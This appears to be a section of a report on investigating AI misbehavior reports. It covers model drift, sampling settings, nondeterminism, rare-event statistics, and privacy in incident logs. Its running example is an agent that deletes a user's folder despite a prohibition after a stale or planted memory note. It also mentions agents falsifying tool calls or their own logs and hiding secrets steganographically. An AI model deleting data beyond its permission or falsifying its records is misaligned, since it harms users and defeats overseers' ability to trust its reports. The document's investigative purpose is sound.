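The model version is still worth recording after a model retires, because the weights are usually kept. Anthropic has committed to preserving them for the long term and hopes to make past models public again at some point. It already gives continued access to Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, but says it can't do this for every model because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number it serves. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. An investigator using any of these routes needs to know which weights to ask for, and a product name isn't enough to identify them.

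### Changes behind an unchanged name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave early evidence that models drift. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%.

Researchers have since tried to catch such changes as they happen. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the fact that some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities for the likeliest next tokens. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records these values. They repeat this at two different times and average the values for each token. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ tokens in all, the difference between the two periods is

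$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The values vary from request to request, so some difference will appear even if nothing has changed. To judge whether $S$ is unusually large, the method repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and counts how often those groups differ as much as the real ones. In tests on open models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

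Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years of monitoring, a little over one per endpoint per year. Most of these endpoints belonged to companies that host other developers' open models, so the rate may not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The method can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new hardware, and a change in what the model outputs after the letter "x" may not affect whether an agent deletes folders. A user could still check whether the endpoint had changed around the date of her incident, if someone was monitoring it. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the values this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*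 (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them and tests it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

A change in a model's behavior is harder to prove when its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its own October 2025 tests of ChatGPT-5 with August results from the benchmark Spiral-Bench, which used the same API name. The balance between harmful and helpful conduct in long conversations had completely reversed. GPT-4o behaved about the same in both sets of tests, so the reversal is less likely to come from differences in how the two teams ran them. This comparison doesn't show how much ChatGPT-5's scores would vary between two runs on the same day.

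Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that every claim of drift needs a null test, in which the tester draws two samples from the same model and measures the gap between them. The gap should be about zero. In the 2023 study of ChatGPT, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the researchers asked again. Kaplan's example of a doubtful finding is a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after an update. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a tester would need about 4,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Running the folder task 50 times before an update and 50 times after it would be too few to detect the change.

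### Temperature, top-p and seed with three tokens

Suppose that an agent has reached the point of deciding what to do about `old_data`, and that only three tokens are possible. One begins a command that spares the folder, one begins a question to the user, and one begins a delete command. The model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The temperature formula then gives these probabilities:

| Token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
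|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 73.1% |
| Ask | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% | 26.9% |
| Delete | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 0% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes deletion almost 12 times as likely, with the same weights and the same context.

Top-p has a more abrupt effect. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches the threshold, drops the rest, and rescales what remains. At temperature 1, the tokens for sparing and asking total 91%, so a threshold of 0.9 removes the delete token, while a threshold of 0.95 keeps it at 9%. If the original agent ran at 0.95 and someone reruns it at 0.9, they will never see a deletion at this step, however many times they try.

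A seed determines the random numbers used in the draw. The software can assign each of the three actions a range between 0 and 1 as wide as its probability, with sparing from 0 to 0.665, asking from 0.665 to 0.910, and deleting from 0.910 to 1. If the seed yields 0.93, the draw lands on delete every time. At temperature 0.5, the boundaries move to 0.867 and 0.984, and the same 0.93 lands on ask. A reader therefore needs the other settings as well as the seed to reproduce the draw.

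A real command consists of many tokens, and each sampled token changes the context for the next. But the outcome of a run often depends on one or two uncertain choices like this one, and the sampling settings matter most at those points.

#### Who can see or set them

People who use a chat window usually can't see or change these settings. Many APIs have let developers set all three, but that is changing. Google deprecated the temperature and top-p parameters on July 21, 2026. Anthropic removed both in the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, which returns an error if a request includes them. Earlier versions already rejected any non-default value for Claude 4.7 and later models. A developer using those models can report the API version and leave the company to report the settings.

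The most important setting to ask about may now be how much the model reasoned before answering, which some chat apps and many APIs let people adjust. Kaplan trained versions of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the models behaved no worse than one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, the same models behaved worse with each increase in that share. Kaplan caused the misbehavior on purpose and in only one small model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. But a reader who tries to reproduce a reported behavior with a different reasoning setting could miss a real problem with the model.

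### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

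All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Presumably the model rated the two continuations almost equally, so a tiny rounding difference could reverse their order and affect the text that followed.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a server can give different outputs for the same request because its batch size changes. The software splits long sums into different pieces depending on how many requests it is processing. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's cores finish their parts of a sum, but the lab found that this doesn't affect the calculations a language model normally uses. When it ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the result was identical each time. A server that received the same requests from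 all its users again would give the same outputs, but no user knows what the others are sending.

The fix is to split every sum the same way, whatever the load. A sum over 1,000 items, for example, always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimization. LMSYS later built on this work and roughly halved the slowdown.

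*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, an approach that needs less computation. The server runs normally, checks its output, and redoes the parts that fail the check. It does this only for requests that need exact repeatability, so the extra computation depends on the number of such requests. The drawback for misbehavior reports is that nobody would have requested repeatability for the session in which the AI deleted a folder, since nobody expected to investigate it.

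Setting a seed doesn't guarantee the same output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random draw, while the rounding in the model's calculations depends on the server. OpenAI has offered both a seed and a code called `system_fingerprint`, which helps developers notice changes on OpenAI's side. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI also warned that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time.

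### An identical output or the same rate

An attempt to reproduce reported misbehavior should aim for the same rate of the behavior rather than the same text. Suppose that rounding shifts the boundary between two tokens' probability ranges by 0.2 percentage points at each step. With the same seed, the new text differs from the old one at a given step only if the random number falls in that gap, which has a 0.2% chance. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one difference is about 86%. So the two texts will probably differ, though the probability of any particular choice has barely changed.

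*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across several processors, batch sizes and models. They were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Many tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain, so differences tend to start where the choice is uncertain. The models showed similar amounts of this noise, and the paper concludes that differences between their benchmark scores more likely reflect real differences in their probabilities or in the length of their answers.

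If a rerun reproduced the user's session word for word, it would confirm that the log was genuine, which is useful if a reader suspects forgery. But the reader would still have only one sample, so she wouldn't know whether the agent deletes the folder in 90% of runs or in 1%. She could estimate the rate roughly from fifty runs with fresh randomness.

Even a reader who only wants to reproduce the rate needs the settings, because a change in temperature or top-p can change the rate or reduce it to zero, as the three-token example shows. Server-side changes can do the same if they are systematic, as Anthropic's compiler bug was in 2025. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding can also affect accuracy, most noticeably in models that reason at length. The reader can ignore the seed unless she is checking for forgery. If the reporter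 doesn't know the other settings, "the app's defaults on October 9" is a usable answer, because the company can look up those defaults and an outsider can use the same app.

### What one hit is worth

The attempt count is the easiest of the seven fields to supply. The user only has to remember how many times she tried and report it honestly, which requires no technical knowledge or access to the provider's systems.

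A 95% interval for the rate can be worked out from one hit in $n$ tries. Its lower limit, $p_L$, is the rate at which seeing even one hit would have had only a 2.5% chance. Its upper limit, $p_U$, is the rate at which seeing no more than one would have had only a 2.5% chance:

$$1-(1-p_L)^n = 0.025 \qquad (1-p_U)^n + n\,p_U(1-p_U)^{n-1} = 0.025$$

With a single try, $p_L$ is 2.5%. The second equation has no solution because one try can't produce more than one hit, so the upper limit is 100%. The last column below gives the chance of seeing the behavior at least once if its true rate is 0.5%.

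| Attempts, with one hit | 95% interval for the rate | Chance of at least one hit at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.25% to 45% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.05% to 11% | 22% |
| 200 | 0.01% to 2.8% | 63% |

The same screenshot could come from a common behavior or a rare one. A reader who learns that it took 200 attempts to produce can rule out a common behavior, but if it happened on the first attempt, she might reasonably suspect one. Without the number of attempts, she knows only that the behavior is possible.

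The count also lets others work out how many times to rerun the input. If the behavior occurs in 5% of runs, someone who reruns the input 20 times still has a 36% chance of never seeing it, so failing to reproduce it is weak evidence against the report. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 runs, or about 600 if the behavior occurs in 0.5% of runs. The number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the rate.

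#### Stopping at the first hit

Most people who try to provoke a behavior stop as soon as they succeed, and so have exactly one success. The behavior's rate can still be estimated if they report how many attempts failed first. If the first success came on the 200th attempt, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%. That is somewhat narrower than the interval for someone who planned 200 attempts and got one success.

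When a reporter stops at the first occurrence of a behavior, dividing one by the number of attempts overstates the rate on average, because reporters who see the behavior early produce very large estimates. If the true rate is 0.5% and many people each stop at the first occurrence, their individual estimates average about 2.7%. Dividing the total occurrences by the total attempts across all reporters avoids most of this error. For example, ten such reporters with 2,000 attempts among them would give an estimate of 0.5%.

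The rate for an input should count only repetitions of that same input. If a reporter tried 40 wordings five times each and one wording worked once, the rate is 1 in 200 for the whole search and 1 in 5 for the wording she posted. Both figures are useful, and a reader who sees only the second will think the behavior far more common than it is.

### Honest counts and silent users

Even if every reporter gives an honest count, readers don't hear from users who saw no misbehavior. Suppose that 10,000 users each run a task ten times and the agent misbehaves in 0.01% of runs. About ten of the 100,000 runs will go wrong. If ten users truthfully post "1 in 10" and the others post nothing, a reader who pools the reports will get a rate of 10%, a thousand times too high.

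The effect grows with the number of users. At a chance of one in a million, 100 million conversations produce about 100 cases. Each of those 100 people could correctly report that it happened on the first try, and the confidence interval for one hit in one attempt would start at 2.5%, which is 25,000 times the true rate. The interval is so far off because its formula assumes that the reader would have seen the result either way, when she sees a report only because something went wrong.

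New runs of the reported input avoid the bias from selective reporting, as long as the tester would publish the result either way. If the behavior never appears in 200 new runs, its rate on that input is probably below about 1.5%. The count must leave out the original occurrence, since it is the reason the input is being tested.

Such runs measure something different from the one-in-a-million figure, though. The overall rate is an average over every input that users send,

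$$p = \sum_x w(x)\,p(x)$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of sessions with input $x$ and $p(x)$ is the chance that the model misbehaves on it. An overall rate of one in a million could mean that every session carries that small risk. It could also mean that one session in 360,000 contains a stale memory note that leads to a deletion 36% of the time. The company has nothing specific to fix in the first case and a clear problem in the second. Fifty reruns of one reported context would tell the two apart, since they would produce about 18 deletions if the context is to blame and almost certainly none if it isn't. This is the strongest reason to collect full inputs even for behaviors that seem vanishingly rare.

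### Behaviors too rare to sample

Companies need to estimate $p$, the rate at which a behavior occurs, before they release a model to millions of users. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that models are now used so much that events almost impossible to see in testing will occur regularly after release. Ordinary sampling can't find these events. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a behavior is much rarer than one in $n$, a test with $n$ samples almost always gives zero hits, whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

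One solution is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the behavior more likely than the real distribution $w$ does, and then corrects for having done so:

$$p = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{q(x)}\,p(x)$$

In the example of the stale note, she could test only sessions that contain such a note, see 18 deletions in 50 runs, and multiply 36% by 1/360,000 to get an overall rate of one in a million. Measuring that rate directly would take many millions of runs. The estimate depends on how accurately she knows how common such notes are, and it misses deletions with other causes. Wu and Hilton tested their methods on a much simpler problem, the chance that a model running at temperature 0 produces one particular token. Applying them to an agent that takes 200 steps would be a large extrapolation.

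Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast risk from a small test. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability $p(x)$, which is the probability that the query produces the behavior. The largest of these values grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate to far more queries than they ran. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries, for behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or taking actions to gain power. A company could use this method to estimate whether any of its next million users is likely to meet a context that reliably causes harm. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling those that users will send.

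Misbehavior reports could give these methods inputs that testers wouldn't have thought of. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability, which applies equally to these reports.

Of the reporting schemes compared earlier, only the medical checklist has an explicit item for the number of attempts. For most reports, it would be enough to ask how many times the reporter ran the same input and how many of those runs showed the behavior. The user in the folder report could answer "one" to both questions within seconds.

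## What privacy and confidentiality keep out of reports

The attempt count is easy to share partly because it contains no information about anyone. The sampling settings and the version of a public model are almost as harmless. The other four fields (system prompt, conversation, tool record and memory state) consist of text that people wrote or an agent collected. Four of the six explanations for the missing folder can be checked only in that text, which may also contain a client's address, a password or an employer's plans.

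### Who wants what withheld

Users have the most personal material at stake. The tool record holds whatever the agent read while it worked, which might include a letter from the user's clinic. The memory state can reveal more than the conversation does, because it condenses months of unrelated sessions, and a note about her medication may be stored next to the one about `old_data`. She can agree to publish facts about herself, but not about the client whose files were in the folder or the brother whose divorce she once asked the agent about. Neither of them knows the record exists or gains anything from its publication.

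Operators have credentials and business secrets to protect. A report can replace each credential with a label for the account, because the explanation of why an AI deleted data may depend on whose permissions a password carried but not on the password's characters. The system prompt is harder to redact because its exact wording may be the cause. Keeping the wording secret often protects little, since outsiders extract prompts anyway and some companies publish theirs. But a shop whose prompt lists its fraud checks would help fraudsters by publishing it. Pustozerova and colleagues give operators another reason for caution. An attacker might target a critical system whose incidents must be reported, solely to force confidential material into the report.

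Developers don't want competitors to train models on their raw reasoning traces or to learn about unreleased models. They also face legal risk, since a record complete enough to show an investigator why an agent misbehaved could also help a plaintiff's lawyer. The wish to avoid this risk grows with the company's fault, which is a reason to give it less weight than other reasons for confidentiality.

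Secrecy serves the public interest when full instructions for reproducing a misbehavior would also be instructions for an attack. Even the folder report poses a mild version of this risk. One sentence in memory raises the chance of deletion from 2% to 36%, and publishing that sentence tells anyone who can plant a note in someone else's agent what to write. Investigators usually wait for a fix before publishing, as happened with EchoLeak. Waiting works less well when the flaw lies in how a model responds to a certain wording, because the same wording may work on other companies' models. If the output itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, the record should go only to people who can fix the flaw.

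### What is left to disclose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimization, meaning that an organization may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. It also limits how long the organization may keep data that identifies people, and it gives health data extra protection. Complete logging is hard to reconcile with these rules because nobody knows in advance which line of a context will matter. A regulator might accept it if a company named incident investigation as its purpose and kept the logs for a fixed period. Pustozerova and colleagues say that researchers have yet to study in depth how to weigh the forensic value of extensive logs against data minimization. The GDPR can also apply to a user who publicly posts a log naming other people, because it exempts only purely personal activity.

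A company may delete records under its default retention policy before any lawyer decides whether to disclose them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Companies revise these periods, so a reporter needs the policy that covered her product on the day of the incident. The agent wrote its stale note three weeks before it deleted the folder, so if her retention period was 30 days, the record of that session would disappear nine days after the deletion. If she took two weeks to file a report, the company could still recover the context in which the agent deleted the folder, but not the session that produced the note. The two-year period wouldn't apply, because she hadn't violated the usage policies. Under a zero-retention contract, the customer's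 own copy would be the only one.

Once it applies, the EU's six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems may be too short for some attacks, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. If an attacker plants material in an agent's memory a little at a time, the earliest log entries may expire before anyone notices. A coding agent on someone's own computer probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the minimum wouldn't apply to it.

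### Twenty million conversations in court

A court can stop a company from deleting records or keeping them secret. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. Law360 reports that in June 2025 District Judge Sidney Stein told OpenAI to keep preserving the logs, despite the company's objection that this raised privacy concerns for its users.

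According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the news organizations first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the news organizations accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

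Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported OpenAI's objection that it knew of no court that had ordered the wholesale production of personal information on this scale. In a November 24 brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims of infringing outputs. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were related to those claims.

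Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found that three safeguards protected them: the reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order covering material the parties exchange. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police tap. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", a deferential test that did not require him to agree with her on every point.

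Wang's reason for wanting the unrelated logs also applies to misbehavior reports. OpenAI's defense is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a license. The defense depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers replace the original articles in the market, and conversations that don't reproduce an article are evidence of whether they do. Similarly, uneventful sessions are evidence of how often agents delete things.

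#### What the redactions did

Removing identifying information became a separate dispute. OpenAI had estimated that it would take about 12 weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). That is roughly 240,000 conversations a day, far too many for people to check by hand. Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called OpenAI's over-redaction of the conversations "frankly mindboggling" and said it had to redo the work and redact less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (2026).

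Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a news aggregator's summary of the filings, gives the plaintiffs' version. They say OpenAI scrambled conversation identifiers and applied billions of redactions, hiding the names of news outlets and reporters and making the logs harder to search. If so, the privacy processing removed much of what the plaintiffs were looking for.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said its limits on sharing logs protected users (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). The sanctions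 could bar OpenAI itself from relying on the 20 million conversations (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). At the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

Most people with a complaint about an AI system can't take this route. The Times alone has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, and only the parties can use the evidence the publishers won.

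### Why removing names isn't enough

In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with each name replaced by a number. Within days, New York Times reporters traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, using her searches about her town, her surname and her ailments.

Chats tend to reveal more than searches do. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, which criticizes Wang's order, cites a chat that Washington Post reporters examined, in which someone asked ChatGPT to draft a complaint to the police. Techdirt argues that a reader could soon identify the writer even without the account details. The reporters found such material after closely reading only 500 chats.

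A few ordinary details in a chat can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a chat mentions that a person is a vet with twins in a town of 30,000 people. If one person in 3,000 is a vet, the town has about ten, and if one vet in 40 has twins, the chance that any of the other nine also has twins is only about 20%. A program that searches for names, phone numbers and addresses might leave all three details in place.

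*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymized or aggregated data, including a study of health data from smartwatches. These findings don't show how many people someone could identify in OpenAI's sample, since OpenAI's processing went well beyond deleting account names. But they do mean that a log without names may still be personal data under the GDPR, which covers any information that someone could reasonably link to a person.

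### Redaction, and substitutes that someone has tested

Redaction can remove evidence of the cause along with the private details. If the user in the folder report blacks out every folder name, readers can see that a folder was listed as a duplicate in a memory note and that the agent deleted a folder, but not that they were the same folder. Consistent labels, such as FOLDER_1 wherever `old_data` appeared, restore the connection. The relabeled record still can't be used for a faithful replay, because the model would receive a different input, and a name beginning with "old" may itself have made deletion more likely.

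The better method is to replace private details with invented ones and then test whether the behavior persists. Suppose the project belongs to an accountant's client, whose name appears in dozens of file paths, and the context includes an email about his illness. The user, or someone helping her, could proceed like this:

1. Invent a name, file names and an email of the same kind and about the same length, and use each substitute everywhere the original appeared, including in tool outputs.
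2. Leave alone the text under suspicion: the note, the cleanup request, the prohibition and the folder's name.
3. Replay the planning step 50 times with the note and 50 times without it, for both versions.

The 200 runs might come out as follows.

| Version | Deletions with the note | Deletions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Substituted | 17 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

She can now publish the substituted version with all four counts. In that version the note raises the deletion rate by 32 percentage points, give or take 14, and anyone with access to the model can check this without learning anything about the client. The counts don't prove that the two versions behave identically. With the note present, their deletion rates differ by 2 points, give or take 19, and reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 700 runs of each version. But the note's large effect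 in both versions is enough to support a claim about cause.

A failed check is also informative. Suppose she had also renamed the folder from `old_data` to `client_files`, and deletions with the note fell to 3 of 50. She would have learned that the folder's name was part of the cause, and she could restore it, since `old_data` identifies nobody. If the name had been private, she could have looked for a substitute that kept the word "old". If she tries ten substitutes before one preserves the behavior, she should say so, for the same reason that she should count her attempts.

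This check requires replaying the original, which the user may not be able to do. An untested substituted log is still worth posting, as long as she says that nobody has tested it. Readers also can't tell an edited log from an invented one, so the method is more useful for finding the cause of an incident than for showing that it happened.

### Sealed logs with a published fingerprint

A cryptographic hash function can help show that a sealed log has not been altered. It turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The holder of a log can publish its string on the day of the incident and keep the log sealed. If a dispute arises months later, an investigator can recompute the string from the log and compare it with the published one.

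A log with many entries can be sealed so that its holder can later open one entry without the rest. Let $m_i$ be entry $i$, and let $r_i$ be a long random string stored with it. The recorder computes

$$c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, m_i) \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of text. Publishing the last value, $h_n$, fixes every entry and their order. To reveal only the system prompt, the holder hands over that entry, its random string and the values $c_i$ for all the others, and the investigator can rebuild $h_n$. The random strings prevent guessing. Without them, an outsider who suspected that an entry read "approve" could hash that word and look for a match.

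The folder report gives a fingerprint in place of the log, so judging the cause has to wait until someone opens the log. Until then, a reader knows only that a record exists. If the provider deletes the log after 30 days, there will be nothing to check the fingerprint against.

A fingerprint also proves only that nobody has changed the log since it was sealed. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent programmed or compromised to do so may manipulate its own logs to conceal malicious activity, and that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme may design an attack that leaves no trace in the reports. They regard the completeness and reliability of incident reports as an open question. METR found falsified tool calls at OpenAI, which shows that part of this worry is realistic. Hashing those transcripts afterwards would have preserved the false entries. The recorder therefore has to seal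 each entry as it arrives and run where the agent can't write to it.

Pustozerova and colleagues also describe ways that reports can leak secrets. Someone could hide protected information inside innocent-looking text, a technique called steganography, and longer reports give them more room to do it. Companies may also use agents to write or analyze reports, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in such an agent could make it disclose information that nobody meant to release. The paper doesn't estimate how likely these threats are, but they are some reason to keep public reports short, even for people who want complete logs to back them up.

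### A replay on an outsider's behalf

Another remedy is for the developer to keep the original context, run tests that an outsider chooses, and return only the counts. For the folder report, the outsider could ask for 50 draws from the original context and 50 after each of four separate edits: removing the operator's line about unused files, removing the earlier cleanup request, removing the stale note, and replacing the empty file listing with a correct one. The developer would return five counts from those 250 draws, and the client's email would never leave the company. The count from the original context would also help show whether chance was the cause, since a rate of 1% would point to bad luck.

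The outsider has to name factors she can't see. The developer could help by listing what the context contained without revealing the text, such as a system prompt of 2,100 tokens, three memory notes and 14 tool outputs, and she could then ask for each to be removed in turn. But very detailed requests would leak the text. If she can ask whether replacing the word "diabetes" changes anything, she will soon know whether the word is there, so the developer would have to limit how specific her requests can be.

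She also has to trust the counts. A fingerprint published earlier commits the developer to one context. She could also mix in a few test contexts she has already run on the public version of the model and compare the developer's counts with hers. The developer would still control the machinery, but careless or dishonest answers would be riskier. OpenAI's comparison of system prompts after the Hugging Face break-in was a partial precedent, though no outsider chose the conditions and OpenAI didn't publish the counts.

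### Coarse categories and totals

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that what a report contains should depend on whether it is meant for public release, reproduction or a court case. For standardized reports, they recommend avoiding narrative text and using categories broad enough that each holds a fair number of reports, since a rare combination of details can identify someone even without a name.

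A few details can make a report unique. Ten product versions, six types of cause, three operating systems and ten kinds of workplace give 1,800 possible combinations, so 500 reports would average about 0.3 per combination, and most would be the only report with theirs. Leaving out the workplace reduces the combinations to 180 and raises the average to nearly three. But with only six types of cause, a stale note, a planted note and a note about the wrong folder are all recorded as "memory", and a reader can't tell which repair would have helped.

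A database could publish only totals, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that people can exploit the release rules. If the database shows only categories with at least five reports, a company can file four fake reports about a rival's product in one category. If that category then appears, the company knows that somebody filed a real one. Pustozerova and colleagues call this a Sybil attack, after the general term for posing as many people at once.

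Differential privacy, which they mention as one release method, guards against this by adding random noise. A release method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of reports $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single report, and any set of possible results $S$,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no published result is more than about 1.65 times as likely with a given report as without it. The standard way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise, which typically changes the count by two or three. A total of 60 deletions is still useful after that change. But a category with no reports would show a count of 3 or more about 11% of the time, and three similar reports were supposed to be the signal for looking into a rare bug. Noise therefore does the most damage where thin reports are most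 valuable. Totals, with or without noise, also lack the details needed to replay an incident.

### Aviation's rule, and fear of exposure

European aviation combines a duty to report with a duty to protect the people named. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 sets up mandatory and voluntary reporting schemes, requires de-identification, and adopts "just culture", under which staff aren't punished for honest mistakes but gross negligence isn't excused. Pustozerova and colleagues cite it as evidence that the law can require reporting without punishing the reporter, and suggest a similar approach for the EU's rules on serious AI incidents.

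They contrast this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where they say worries about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. The treaty has no system of inspections to verify compliance. Negotiations on one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect companies' confidential information. The example shows that a disclosure rule can fail before it takes effect if the people bound by it expect it to expose their secrets. But a treaty between governments is a loose analogy for rules that bind a software company, and the example doesn't show how many AI incidents go unreported for this reason.

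Removing identifying details makes it harder to find the cause of an incident, but less so in aviation than it would in AI. A pilot's name seldom helps explain a near miss on a runway, and an analyst without it still has the aircraft type, the weather and the exchange with the tower. In an agent's context, the text that identifies people is also part of the input, so somebody has to test whether changing it changes the behavior. The identity of the person filing the report is an exception, because it almost never explains what the agent did. A form can leave it out without losing anything a reader needs to judge the cause.
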